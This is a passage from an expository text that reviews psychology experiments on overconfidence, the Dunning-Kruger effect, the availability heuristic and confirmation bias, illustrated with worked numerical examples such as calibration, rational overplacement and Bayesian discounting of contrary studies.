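People were equally confident on both kinds of question but were right less often on the selected ones, as Gigerenzer's theory predicts. Juslin and colleagues then compared only hard sets, matched so that people got 65% right in each. Overconfidence was ten points on selected questions and five on random ones, so selection explains about half of the overconfidence on hard questions. About half of the random sets came from their own laboratory. However, they found no significant difference between the Swedish results, which were mostly theirs, and those from elsewhere.

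Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked the Konstanz students how many of the 50 general-knowledge questions they had got right. The students guessed about 25, close to the actual total of about 26, but their confidence in individual answers was too high, implying a total of about 33. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), Gigerenzer argues that overconfidence in single answers does not violate probability theory, because on some views a probability has no meaning for a single case. But an overconfident person who bets on each answer at the odds implied by her confidence will lose money, whatever she thinks about the total.

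### Random error in confidence ratings

Someone who feels 80% sure may write 70% on a confidence scale one day and 90% the next. In 1994, Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued that this inconsistency alone can make people look overconfident. Their paper, *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, tries to explain why researchers who study how people revise their opinions usually find too little confidence, while researchers who study calibration usually find too much.

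Suppose a woman answers 200 questions. She has a 90% chance of being right on 100 of them and a 70% chance on the others, and she judges these chances perfectly. But on 20 questions of each kind, she makes a slip and marks 70% when she means 90%, or the reverse. A calibration researcher looks at the 100 answers she marked 90%. Of these, 80 really had a 90% chance of being right and 20 had a 70% chance, so she gets 72 + 14 = 86 right and appears overconfident. Another researcher looks at the 100 questions on which her true chance was 90%. Her average rating for these was 86%, so on the same quiz she appears underconfident.

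In this example, her errors cancel out overall, so she claims 80% on average and gets 80% right. They cannot cancel at the ends of the scale. If she is purely guessing, her rating should be 50%, the lowest the scale allows, so any error makes her look overconfident, while any error when she is certain makes her look underconfident. Random error therefore produces a hard-easy effect by itself. Juslin and colleagues estimated the size of this error from their own data and found that it would add about six points of overconfidence on a quiz where people got half the answers right. The Konstanz students got 53% right and were overconfident by almost 14 points, so error of that size would explain less than half of their overconfidence.

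The hard-easy effect also comes partly from how researchers calculate overconfidence. They use the share of right answers to measure how hard a quiz was, then subtract that same share from average confidence to measure overconfidence. Suppose a man would get 75% right in the long run and always says he is 75% confident. By luck, he gets 70% on one quiz and 80% on another. The first counts as the harder quiz and shows five points of overconfidence, while the second shows five points of underconfidence.

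Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, avoided this problem by using one half of the questions to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence, so that luck on one half could not affect the other. The hard-easy effect was then no longer significant. Juslin and colleagues applied the same method to their own random questions and also corrected for the ends of the scale. Before these corrections, overconfidence was about six percentage points higher on quizzes where people got ten percentage points fewer answers right. After them, the difference was two points, with a margin of error wide enough to include both zero and more than four points.

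Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out mathematically when the hard-easy effect must appear, and concluded that every type of judge will show it in almost all realistic situations. Finding the effect is therefore not evidence of any particular flaw in how people think.

### Rational people who rate themselves above the median

Surveys in which most people say they are better than average seem to prove overplacement, since only half of a group can be above the median. In a 1981 study described in *Overestimating the Self, Outranking the Group*, 88% of American students and 77% of Swedish students thought they were safer than the median driver.

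The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra proved in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011) that such figures can arise even if everyone is rational. Consider 100 new drivers, 50 good and 50 poor, none of whom knows which group she is in. In the first year, no good driver has an accident, while 20 of the poor ones do. That leaves 80 drivers with clean records, including all 50 good ones. Each of the 80 can work out that her chance of being a good driver is 50 in 80, or 62.5%. If a researcher asks whether she is in the better half, she should say she probably is. So 80% of the drivers rationally rate themselves above the median.

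Rational drivers' probabilities of being good must still add up to the actual number of good drivers. Here, 80 drivers at 62.5% and 20 at zero make 50 good drivers. This limits how many can rate themselves highly. Anyone who thinks she is more likely than not to be in the top tenth must put the chance at 50% or more, so at most 20% of rational drivers can think so. For the top half, the limit is 100%, so the figure of 88% does not prove bias. To show overplacement, a researcher has to ask people for their probability of being in the top half, or find a case where more people rate themselves highly than the limit allows.

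Benoît and Dubra later joined Moore in two experiments that met this standard. On easy quizzes, people placed themselves higher than a rational group that understood the quizzes well could have. So overplacement is sometimes real, but the usual surveys cannot measure it, and on hard tasks people often place themselves too low.

### Why overprecision survives best

Overestimation and overplacement change direction with the difficulty of the task, but overprecision did not in Moore and Healy's experiment. For each set of probabilities a participant gave, they found the range of scores whose total probability was closest to 90%. These ranges contained the actual score 73% of the time. Participants were too sure on easy, medium and hard quizzes, in every round, and about other people's scores as well as their own. Moore and Healy's theory does not explain this overprecision.

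The hit rate depended heavily on what people knew. It was 55% before they took a quiz and 86% afterwards, which was still slightly too low. The 55% figure may partly reflect the design, because the researchers made a third of the quizzes very easy and a third very hard, so extreme scores were common. But participants had 18 rounds to notice this and widen their ranges.

Measured overconfidence also depends on how a researcher asks the question. According to Juslin and colleagues, studies from the late 1990s, including Klayman's, found much more overconfidence when people gave ranges than when they rated their confidence in answers to two-choice questions. Juslin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to random error, which affects the two tasks differently, and some to people starting from a best guess and adjusting it too little. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman argued in 2004 that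 random error was not the main cause, and that people consider too little evidence, with too much of it favoring one side.

This dispute is about the cause of overprecision, and the ranges are too narrow whichever explanation is right. If a person's guesses contain random error, a range she is 90% sure of should be wide enough to allow for it. But when she rates her confidence in a two-choice answer, random error can make her look overconfident at one point on the scale and underconfident at another, even if she is calibrated. The evidence for overprecision is therefore strongest for ranges. On two-choice questions drawn at random, people are close to calibrated on average.

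### The Dunning-Kruger effect

In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning published four studies in which students took tests of logical reasoning, English grammar or sense of humour, and estimated how they had done compared with their peers. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average, better than only 12% of the group, but put themselves at the 62nd. The best students tended to rank themselves too low.

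Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that a student who does not know a rule of grammar will get the question wrong and, for the same reason, will not notice the mistake. In support, they found that students given some training in logic became better at judging their own performance. The claim is about particular skills, not about stupid people in general. The worst students rated themselves too highly, but still lower than the top students rated themselves.

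Critics replied that regression to the mean would produce much the same results. Suppose that people's self-ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with their actual ranks and are equally spread out, and that everyone is somewhat flattering to themselves, so the average self-rating is the 65th percentile. The expected self-rating of someone at the 12th percentile is then

65 + 0.3 × (12 − 50) = 53.6

For someone at the 88th percentile, the self-rating is 76.4. The weak student's self-rating is about 42 points too high and the strong student's about 12 points too low, although the same rule applies to both and neither is unusually bad at judging their own ability. The usual graph, which groups people into quarters by test score and plots each group's average self-rating, would look similar whether or not Kruger and Dunning's explanation was true.

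In 2006, Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Klayman found that on harder tasks the best performers misjudged their rank more than the worst performers did. This fits Moore and Healy's theory, because people tend to rank themselves low on hard tasks, which happens to be correct for the worst performers.

A test for a double burden needs a prediction that does not also follow from regression to the mean. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski reasoned that if the least able people had unusually poor insight, their self-ratings should be more scattered than other people's, and the link between ability and self-rating should be weaker among them. They compared measured and self-rated intelligence in 929 people and found neither pattern.

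Other researchers have measured insight directly, by checking whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. In 2019, Robert McIntosh and colleagues found signs that poor performers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, though perhaps not by enough to explain the effect. In 2022, McIntosh and another group concluded that poor performers have less information but use it just as well as skilled people. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths took a view closer to the original explanation in 2021. They built a model of a rational person estimating her own score, and found that it fitted the data better if low performers in the model were less sensitive to evidence of their mistakes.

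A rational model can also produce the effect without that assumption. In *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, Levy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2015) had people play a double-or-quits game in which the task became steadily harder. On average, the players became overconfident faster than they learned how good they were. The researchers reproduced both the hard-easy effect and the Dunning-Kruger effect with a model of people who revise their beliefs sensibly but are unsure of their ability, look only a short way ahead and cannot see small differences.

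It is well established that poor performers often rate themselves too highly, but the evidence that they are especially unable to see their own incompetence is much weaker. If such an inability exists, it explains only part of the pattern that made the effect famous.

### From quiz answers to personal convictions

Researchers can draw German cities at random because a complete list exists. Nobody has a list of everything a person believes about health, politics or her colleagues, so researchers can't draw a fair sample to measure how overconfident she is in general. The near-perfect calibration on random city questions may suggest that people are well calibrated about most everyday matters, but people rarely argue about which of two cities is larger. The beliefs they do argue about may be more like the question about New York and Rome, because a normally reliable clue often leads to the wrong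 answer. If so, the selected quizzes are a poor guide to beliefs in general but a better one to disputed beliefs.

Most quiz questions, such as whether Buddha was born before Aristotle, also give people no reason to prefer one answer, whereas a student may care a great deal whether her career choice was wise. Moore and Healy state that motives do affect confidence, but that their theory does not cover those effects. Juslin and colleagues limit their conclusion, that there is no general bias, to questions of fact. They suggest that questions about a person's own abilities and prospects may work differently.

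Binnendyk and Pennycook looked for a link between quiz confidence and more important beliefs. They flashed ten distorted images on a screen for a fraction of a second each and asked people to identify what was in them, such as a chimpanzee or a baseball player. People got about six out of ten right, slightly better than chance, but their estimates of their scores had almost no relation to their actual scores, so a high estimate was a sign of unfounded confidence. People who gave high estimates were also more likely to believe conspiracy theories and were worse at telling true news headlines from false ones. This suggests that some people are more overconfident than others across very different subjects. But the finding is a correlation, and a high estimate on the image test doesn't show that any particular belief is false or too firmly held.

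Some important estimates can only be checked against events. In *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Plous gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 on the programme's twenty-fifth mission. Before the accident, NASA's official estimate of the risk was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. At that rate, the chance of losing a shuttle within 25 launches would have been about one in 4,000. NASA officials could have been perfectly calibrated on a general-knowledge quiz and still badly wrong about the shuttle.

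## Experiments on judging frequency by what comes to mind

People often have to estimate how common something is without records to check, as Becher did with his unit's busy nights. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people tend to rely on availability, the ease with which examples come to mind. For example, someone might estimate the divorce rate in her town by thinking of divorced acquaintances.

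Judging frequency by what comes to mind is usually sensible, because people meet common things more often than rare ones, and repetition strengthens memory. People can also sense how much they could recall. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 28 people had seven seconds to estimate how many examples of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the average number of examples people named.

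The method fails when people remember some kinds of case better than others. Suppose that one night in ten on a hospital ward is chaotic, and that a nurse remembers 60% of the chaotic nights but only 20% of the quiet ones. Out of 1,000 nights, she remembers 60 chaotic ones and 180 quiet ones, so chaotic nights make up a quarter of her memories. In general, if the true share of striking cases is p, and she remembers a fraction a of those and a fraction b of the rest, their share in her memory is

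pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

This equals p only if a equals b. The formula does not include the number of nights, so a longer career will not correct her impression.

### Letters and famous names

Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. The median estimate for each letter was that it came first twice as often as third. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people made this mistake because it is easier to think of words that begin with K, for example, than words with K in third place. Offering payment for accuracy made no difference.

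The result has held up well. In 2016, a project called Many Labs 3 found the same error with about 2,900 people, according to *Availability*, a page from FORRT, an organisation that tracks replications.

The explanation that people judge by how easily words come to mind is less secure. Tversky and Kahneman chose their five letters from the eight consonants that are more common in third place than in first, but most consonants are more common in first place. Someone who simply assumes that consonants tend to come first could therefore be right about most consonants and wrong about all five in the experiment, without trying to recall any words.

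Another of their experiments avoids this problem, because the researchers compiled the lists themselves. People listened to a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, while others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

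Separate groups tried to write down the names, and on average they recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. This suggests a rival explanation, that people count accurately from a biased sample. A listener who recalled the average number of each kind and counted them would conclude that 59% of the names belonged to the more famous sex, though the true figure was 49%. She could reach that estimate without noticing how easily any name came to her.

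### Causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues studied how people judged the frequency of 41 causes of death in the United States. In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, chose the more common cause in each of 106 pairs. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes.

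In another experiment, 74 students estimated how many people died of each cause in a year. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told 40 of them that motor accidents killed 50,000. These are some of that group's average estimates, calculated in a way that limits the effect of extreme guesses:

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
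| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The students' estimates were generally higher for causes that killed more people, but the differences between them were far too small. Heart disease killed over 300,000 times as many people as botulism, but the students' estimate for it was only 68 times as high.

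This flattening can be explained without availability. When people have only a vague idea of how many deaths a cause produces, their estimates stay close to a middling value, as with quiz scores in Moore and Healy's theory. That value is too high for rare causes and too low for common ones. The figure the researchers supplied also affected the estimates. Other students, who were told instead that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year, gave lower estimates for 34 of the 41 causes.

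However, a pull towards the middle cannot by itself put two causes of death in the wrong order. The students thought that homicide killed more people than suicide, and floods more than asthma, when the reverse was true. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that sensational deaths were easier to remember and that newspapers reported them too often. They went through 184 issues of the local paper and found reports of 278 deaths by homicide, 29 by suicide and none from diabetes.

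*The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) tested the claim, now taught in many textbooks, that people overestimate dramatic dangers because of the news. It used the 1978 data and two later studies, of 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland, to compare how causes of death ranked by actual deaths, media coverage and people's estimates. In all three countries the media gave too much coverage to dramatic causes, but only the Americans of 1978 overestimated them. Taken together, the three sets of estimates were about seven times more likely if drama made no difference than if it did.

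In all three studies, people gave higher estimates for causes of death they had come across more often in their own social circles. This is still a form of availability, but it suggests that people can discount vivid news stories and rely on what has happened to people they know. This was reasonable here, because the cases people recalled from their own circles matched the true ranking somewhat better than media coverage did.

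Pachur analysed group averages, though. An average over 85 people draws on the acquaintances of all 85, while each person knows only her own. Lichtenstein and colleagues pointed out that students know few people old enough to die of a stroke, which may be one reason their estimate for strokes was so low.

### Why one's own experience comes to mind so easily

When married couples share tasks, each partner remembers his or her own part best. In *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (1979), Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked 37 couples about 20 activities, such as making breakfast and cleaning the house. Husbands and wives separately marked on a line how much of the responsibility was theirs. If both were accurate, their shares would add up to the whole line. The average total was higher than that for 16 of the 20 activities, and 27 of the couples claimed too much overall. The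 totals do not show which partner was wrong. If a wife claims 70% and her husband claims 50%, she may be right and he may be exaggerating.

Ross and Sicoly also asked for examples of what each partner had done. People gave about 11 examples of their own contributions and 8 of their spouse's, and those with the largest gap between the two tended to overclaim the most.

Partners can honestly claim more than their share of the cooking even if they correctly count the dinners they remember. Suppose a husband and wife each cook 50 dinners. If each remembers 40 of their own and 20 of the other's, each will claim 40 out of 60, or 67%, and their claims will add up to 133%.

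Such a gap in memory has ordinary causes. When the wife cooks, she plans the meal, buys the food and stands at the stove, but she may see only the finished meal when her husband cooks. Vanity could add to the effect but cannot fully explain it, because couples also claimed too much responsibility for bad things, such as causing arguments. In another of Ross and Sicoly's experiments, students who first thought about what their thesis supervisor had contributed gave the supervisor more of the credit than students who first thought about their own work. People's judgments therefore depend on what they can remember at the time, as well as on what they were there to see.

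People also seem to give too little thought to their partner's share, however much of it they can remember. Three studies in *On the genesis of inflated (and deflated) judgments of responsibility* (2009) found that people estimating their share of joint work concentrate on their own contributions. This can make them claim too little as well as too much. If a couple rarely clean the oven, each may think "I hardly ever do that" and claim less than half, without considering that the other hardly ever does it either.

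The same thing can happen when people compare their experience with someone else's. A doctor remembers her own patients' faces and what she felt when one of them got worse, but knows a colleague's patients only from a few remarks. If the two disagree about how often a treatment fails, each will recall many more examples from her own practice, even if both have treated the same number of people.

### Ease of recall or number of examples

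A person who can recall many examples usually finds them easy to recall, so the 1973 experiments cannot show whether she relies on the number of examples or the ease of recalling them. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, found a way to separate the two. They asked 40 female students in Germany to describe either six or 12 occasions when they had behaved assertively, or six or 12 when they had behaved unassertively. Most people could think of eight or nine but struggled to find more than ten. The students then rated their own assertiveness on a ten-point scale.

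If people judge by the number of examples, a student who has just listed 12 assertive acts should rate herself as more assertive than one who has listed six. If they judge by ease, she should rate herself as less assertive, because an assertive person would not have had to search so hard. The ratings followed ease:

| Examples requested | Average rating after assertive examples | Average rating after unassertive examples |
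|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

Each group had only about ten students, and the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A second experiment with 158 students found the same pattern, and this time the result met that standard. The researchers also checked whether students who had to list 12 examples had padded their lists with weak ones. Judges who rated a sample of the lists found that the last two examples on the long lists were at least as strong as the last two on the short ones.

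In a third experiment, 78 students listened to meditation music while they searched their memories. The researchers told some that the music helped people recall assertive behaviour and others that it helped people recall unassertive behaviour. When the music could explain how easy or hard the search felt, the pattern reversed, and students who had listed 12 assertive examples rated themselves as more assertive (4.8 on a nine-point scale) than those who had listed six (3.9). They seem to have ignored the feeling of ease once they had another explanation for it.

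The LessWrong forum post *availability heuristic considered ambiguous* describes a 1995 experiment in which Michaela Wänke and colleagues took a similar approach to letters. Participants wrote down ten words with T in third place and ten that began with T, so the number of examples was fixed. They still judged words beginning with T to be much more common. Other participants did the task on paper printed with faint Ts. Those told that the paper would help them think of words beginning with T gave lower estimates for such words than those told it would get in the way.

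Later tests have often failed to find the effect of ease, including several preregistered ones, meaning the researchers fixed their plans before collecting data. *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments*, from 2026, tested whether headlines seem more credible when supporting reasons come to mind easily, first with 128 people and then with 135, and found the effect limited, as its title indicates. *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning* describes two experiments, with 392 people in all, on how people come to like or dislike something after seeing it paired with pleasant or unpleasant things. Asking participants to recall only a few of those things made the task easier but did not change their attitudes. People who happened to find recall easier did have stronger attitudes, but a good memory for the pairings could explain both the easier recall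 and the stronger attitudes.

Attempts to repeat the assertiveness experiment have also failed. One, with 661 people, found no evidence of an effect on their ratings. According to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), researchers repeated 12 experiments with a large, nationally representative sample, and the assertiveness experiment was the only one that failed to replicate.

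Published studies as a whole are more favourable to the finding by Schwarz and colleagues. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) pooled 263 studies that asked people for either a few examples or many, and found a medium-sized effect in the same direction. The feeling of ease explained between a third and a half of the effect. They also found signs that failed studies had gone unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the effect by up to a third. Direct replications don't have that problem, so their failures are strong evidence against the assertiveness result. The finding that memorable things seem more common than they are does not depend on that result, because a biased set of examples is enough to produce the error.

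### What "I see this all the time" can show

A plumber says that he sees a certain boiler break down all the time. If he is honest, this is good evidence that the boiler breaks down and that he can easily think of cases, but weak evidence of how likely any one boiler is to fail. Suppose that his town has 9,000 boilers of this model, of which 2% fail each year, and 1,000 of a rival model, of which 5% fail. He will hear of 180 failures of the first and 50 of the second, so he will see the more reliable boiler break down more than three times as often. To compare the models, he needs to divide each one's failures by the number installed, which he cannot work out from remembering his repairs.

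Sometimes people claim that two things go together, such as full moons and busy wards. Tversky and Kahneman describe experiments from the 1960s by Loren and Jean Chapman, who showed people with no clinical training a set of patients' drawings together with descriptions of the patients. People greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes, a link that many clinicians then believed in without good evidence. They made this error even though they had seen the material for every patient, and even when the Chapmans had arranged it so that the opposite was true. People already associated suspicion with eyes, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people take a strong association as a sign that they have often seen the two things together. Someone who says she always sees a link may be reporting an association she had before she began to look.

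Knowing about availability does not seem to protect people from it. Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 students that memorable and well-publicised deaths seem more common than they are, and asked them not to let this influence their answers. These students did no better than students who were not warned. In a second attempt, students saw earlier participants' wrong answers and tried to improve on them. Those who had read a detailed explanation of the bias got closer to the truth 54% of the time, compared with 52% for those who hadn't.

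A written tally works better than trying to remember fairly, as long as it includes the uneventful cases. A nurse who suspects that full moons bring trouble could rate how troublesome every shift was from 1 to 5 before she goes home, and look up the phases of the moon only at the end of the year.

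## Experiments on how people test and defend their beliefs

A nurse who has rated every shift for a year still has to decide which nights to compare, whether an odd night counts as trouble, and how far to change her mind when she sees the totals. Confirmation bias can affect all three decisions. Psychologists have mostly studied them separately, as searching for evidence, interpreting it and updating a belief. They have found the clearest signs of bias in interpretation.

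### Choosing what to look for

The best-known experiment on how people search for evidence is a number puzzle. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. Each student wrote down other sets of three numbers, and after each set Wason told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt "highly confident" that they had found it.

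The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. This is how one 19-year-old student got there in 17 minutes:

| Sets she tried | Did they fit? | Rule she then announced |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; 1, 3, 5 | Yes, all four | Start with any number and add two each time |
| 2, 6, 10; 1, 50, 99 | Yes, both | The middle number is the average of the other two |
| 3, 10, 17; 0, 3, 6 | Yes, both | The gaps between neighbouring numbers are equal |
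| 12, 8, 4 | No | Add the same number each time |
| 1, 4, 9 | Yes | Any three numbers in order of size |

Her first four sets all went up by two, so they would have fitted whether or not her first rule was correct. She then announced almost the same rule three times in different words, and kept trying evenly spaced numbers. She learned from the "no" for 12, 8, 4 that the numbers had to rise, but that answer couldn't show that the gaps could differ. To find that out, she needed a set that broke her own rule and still got a "yes", as 1, 4, 9 finally did.

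Of the 29 students, six were right the first time they announced a rule, 22 were wrong, and one never announced a rule. If "highly confident" means 90% sure, only about three of the 28 who announced a rule should have been wrong. Those who were right the first time had tried eight sets of numbers on average, compared with fewer than four for those who were wrong. One student, who decided after three sets that "these numbers can hardly have any other connection", gave up after 45 minutes.

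Ten of the 22 students who were wrong the first time found the rule on their second attempt. But in 16 of 31 cases, a student who heard that a rule was wrong next tried a set that still fitted it.

Wason concluded that few intelligent young adults test their beliefs spontaneously. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that the students were using a method that usually works. They called it positive testing, which means examining cases where one expects the answer to be "yes". Whether it exposes a mistake depends on how the belief differs from the truth. In one of their examples, a manufacturer believes that television commercials are the way to advertise its products:

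| What actually works | Trying television commercials | Trying other advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Any visual medium | They all work, so the mistake stays hidden | A magazine advertisement works, which exposes the mistake |
| Humour, in any medium | A serious commercial fails, which exposes the mistake | A funny radio advertisement works, which exposes the mistake |
| Prime-time television only | A daytime commercial fails, which exposes the mistake | It all fails, as expected, so the mistake stays hidden |

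The first row describes the situation of Wason's students. The numbers 2, 4, 6 suggest rules narrower than "increasing order", and no positive test can show that a rule is too narrow.

In ordinary life, people seldom know which row describes their situation. Klayman and Ha showed that positive tests are then often more likely to reveal a mistake, because people usually want to explain something uncommon. Suppose that 100 of a town's 10,000 adults have a disease, and a doctor thinks she can identify them from certain risk factors. Her rule picks out 100 people, of whom 60 have the disease and 40 are healthy. It misses 40 patients among the other 9,900 adults. Examining someone she suspects therefore has a 40% chance of revealing a mistake, compared with about 0.4% for someone she does not suspect.

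In general, if a rule picks out about as many cases as actually have the property, and p is the share of all cases that have it, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely as a negative test to expose a mistake. Here that is 0.99/0.01, or 99 times. When p is a half, the two tests are equally likely to expose one. But if the disease is highly contagious, missing a patient is the more serious error, and the doctor should examine some of the people she does not suspect, even though each is unlikely to have it.

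Positive testing does the most harm when a belief is true but too narrow. Suppose a woman thinks red wine gives her headaches, when any alcohol does. She can drink red wine every Saturday, get a headache every Sunday and grow surer each week without finding out that other drinks have the same effect. She would be more likely to find out if she drank white wine on a few evenings instead.

Klayman and Ha describe a change to Wason's task that made people much more successful. In 1980 Ryan Tweney and colleagues told participants that every set of numbers was either a "DAX" or a "MED" and asked them to find both rules. Increasing sets were DAX and all others were MED. Participants ran even fewer tests in which they expected a "no", but positive tests of one rule exposed mistakes about the other. The wine drinker could do the same by looking for a rule that explains her headache-free Sundays.

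Avoiding people who disagree is a different habit from testing cases where one expects a "yes." In 2009, William Hart and colleagues pooled 91 studies of this avoidance. Given a choice, people modestly preferred information that agreed with them, by about a third of a standard deviation.

### Interpreting what one finds

A positive test is useful only if the person accepts a negative result. Wason's students could not argue with his answers, but most evidence is easier to dispute.

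Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it did and the other that it did not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers swapped the results for half the participants, so each method supported deterrence for one half and contradicted it for the other. Both supporters and opponents found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted, whichever method it used.

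Participants also said that reading the two studies had strengthened their original opinions, so that the camps had moved further apart. This result became famous as attitude polarization, but it is less secure. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) reports four studies that again found a substantial bias in how people judged essays on controversial issues. People reported that their attitudes to capital punishment had become more extreme, but comparing their attitudes before and after reading did not show this change. A 1996 paper, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguishes between people who move from a moderate position to an extreme one and people who start out neutral and form an opinion. The first change happened after people read mixed evidence, but infrequently.

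People can misread their own experience as well as research such as the death-penalty studies. An illusory correlation is a perceived link between two unrelated things, such as suspicion and peculiar eyes in the Chapmans' drawings. In *Illusory Correlation*, Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld (2021) give the everyday examples of linking the full moon to strange behaviour and rainy weather to joint pain.

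Donald Redelmeier, a doctor, and Amos Tversky studied the belief that weather affects arthritis pain in 1996. The Los Angeles Times' *The Rain in Spain Is Not Related to Your Pain* (1996) describes how 18 arthritis patients, 17 of whom held this belief, recorded their pain twice a month for 15 months. The researchers compared the records with local weather reports and found no relationship. They also showed 97 students four pairs of graphs, supposedly of a patient's daily pain and the air pressure. The numbers were random, yet students said they saw a strong link in two of the pairs.

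In *Why patients blame the weather for their aching joints* (Boodman, 2017), Redelmeier suggests that patients look up at the clouds when a knee aches and ignore them when it doesn't. He says people "seize on times that support their ideas" and misread the ambiguous ones. He began to doubt the link between weather and joint pain in 1982 at a nursing station in Labrador, where the weather was terrible but patients' joints seemed little worse than in Toronto. That was also one doctor's impression, and he was right to go on and collect records.

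Each patient produced only about 30 records, too few for a correlation below about 0.36 to be statistically significant. A weak link could therefore have gone undetected, and later studies disagree about whether one exists. *How the weather affects the pain of citizen scientists* (Dixon, Beukenhorst and colleagues, 2019) analysed daily reports from 2,658 people in Britain with long-term pain and found that flare-ups were somewhat more common on humid, windy and low-pressure days. *Association between weather features and symptoms in hand osteoarthritis* (Pezot, Lacoste-Badie and colleagues, 2025) compared the symptoms of 377 patients in Paris with the weather over the previous three days. It found no significant link between the weather and its main measure of pain, but it did find one for two counts of tender joints. A review announced by the University of Sydney (2024) pooled studies with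 more than 15,000 participants and found that temperature, humidity, air pressure and rainfall do not seem to raise the risk of knee, hip or lower back symptoms.

Even if the British result is right, the effect is too small to explain why patients are so sure. The worst combination of weather raised the odds of a flare-up by just over 20% compared with an average day. Someone with a 4% chance of a flare-up on an average day would have a chance of just under 5% on a day with the worst weather, or less than one extra flare-up in 100 such days. Nobody could notice that difference without keeping records. Participants most often blamed rain and cold, but neither was linked to flare-ups. Dixon and colleagues argue that this makes it less likely that people's beliefs influenced their reports, though the link with air pressure appeared only among people who already believed strongly that the weather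 mattered.

### When it is reasonable to discount contrary evidence

Someone with good grounds for a belief should be more suspicious of a study that contradicts it, even though marking a study down because of its result looks like prejudice. Suppose half of all studies on some question are sound and always reach the right answer, while the other half are no better than a coin toss. A doctor is 95% sure, on good evidence, that a vaccine does not cause a certain illness, and then a new study reports that it does.

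If the vaccine causes the illness, the chance of such a report is 75%, because all the sound studies and half of the unsound ones will find it. If it does not, the chance is 25%. For the doctor, the overall chance of the report was

0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.275

The probability that a study reports harm is 0.275, and unsound studies account for 0.25 of that, since half of all studies are unsound and half of those report harm. So she should now think the study is 91% likely to be unsound (0.25/0.275). The same calculation gives 34% for a colleague who was 95% sure that the vaccine did cause the illness. They disagree sharply about the study's quality, though neither has made a mistake. Lord and colleagues' finding that each side preferred the study supporting its view therefore doesn't prove that anyone was irrational.

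The doctor's confidence should still fall, from 95% to 86%. She may doubt the study, but its probable faults are not further evidence that she was right. If a second study of the same kind then reports no harm, the two cancel out and her confidence should return to 95%.

Contrary to this reasoning, Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that mixed evidence can drive people apart even when everyone evaluates it without bias. This can happen when people have different background knowledge, for instance. Suppose murders rise by 2% after a state introduces the death penalty. Someone with good reason to think murders were rising by 5% elsewhere will see a sign of deterrence, while someone with good reason to think they were falling elsewhere will see the opposite. Both interpretations are sensible given what each person knows, and the two people now disagree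 more than before.

In 2019 Peter Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments, with over 18,000 participants, that tested whether people judge the same information more favourably when it suits their politics. They did, with an average correlation of about 0.25 that was almost the same for liberals and conservatives. In 2020 Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pointed out that most such experiments cannot separate party loyalty from honest differences in what people already believed. The 0.25 is a fair measure of how far people's judgments favour their own side, but an unknown part of it may be reasonable rather than biased.

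### Good news, bad news and corrections

People can find the right evidence, read it fairly and still change their minds too little. Several researchers have asked whether people underreact more when the evidence is bad news.

In 2011 Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their own chances of suffering 80 misfortunes, told them how common each one was, and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the actual rate was lower than their own guess than when it was higher.

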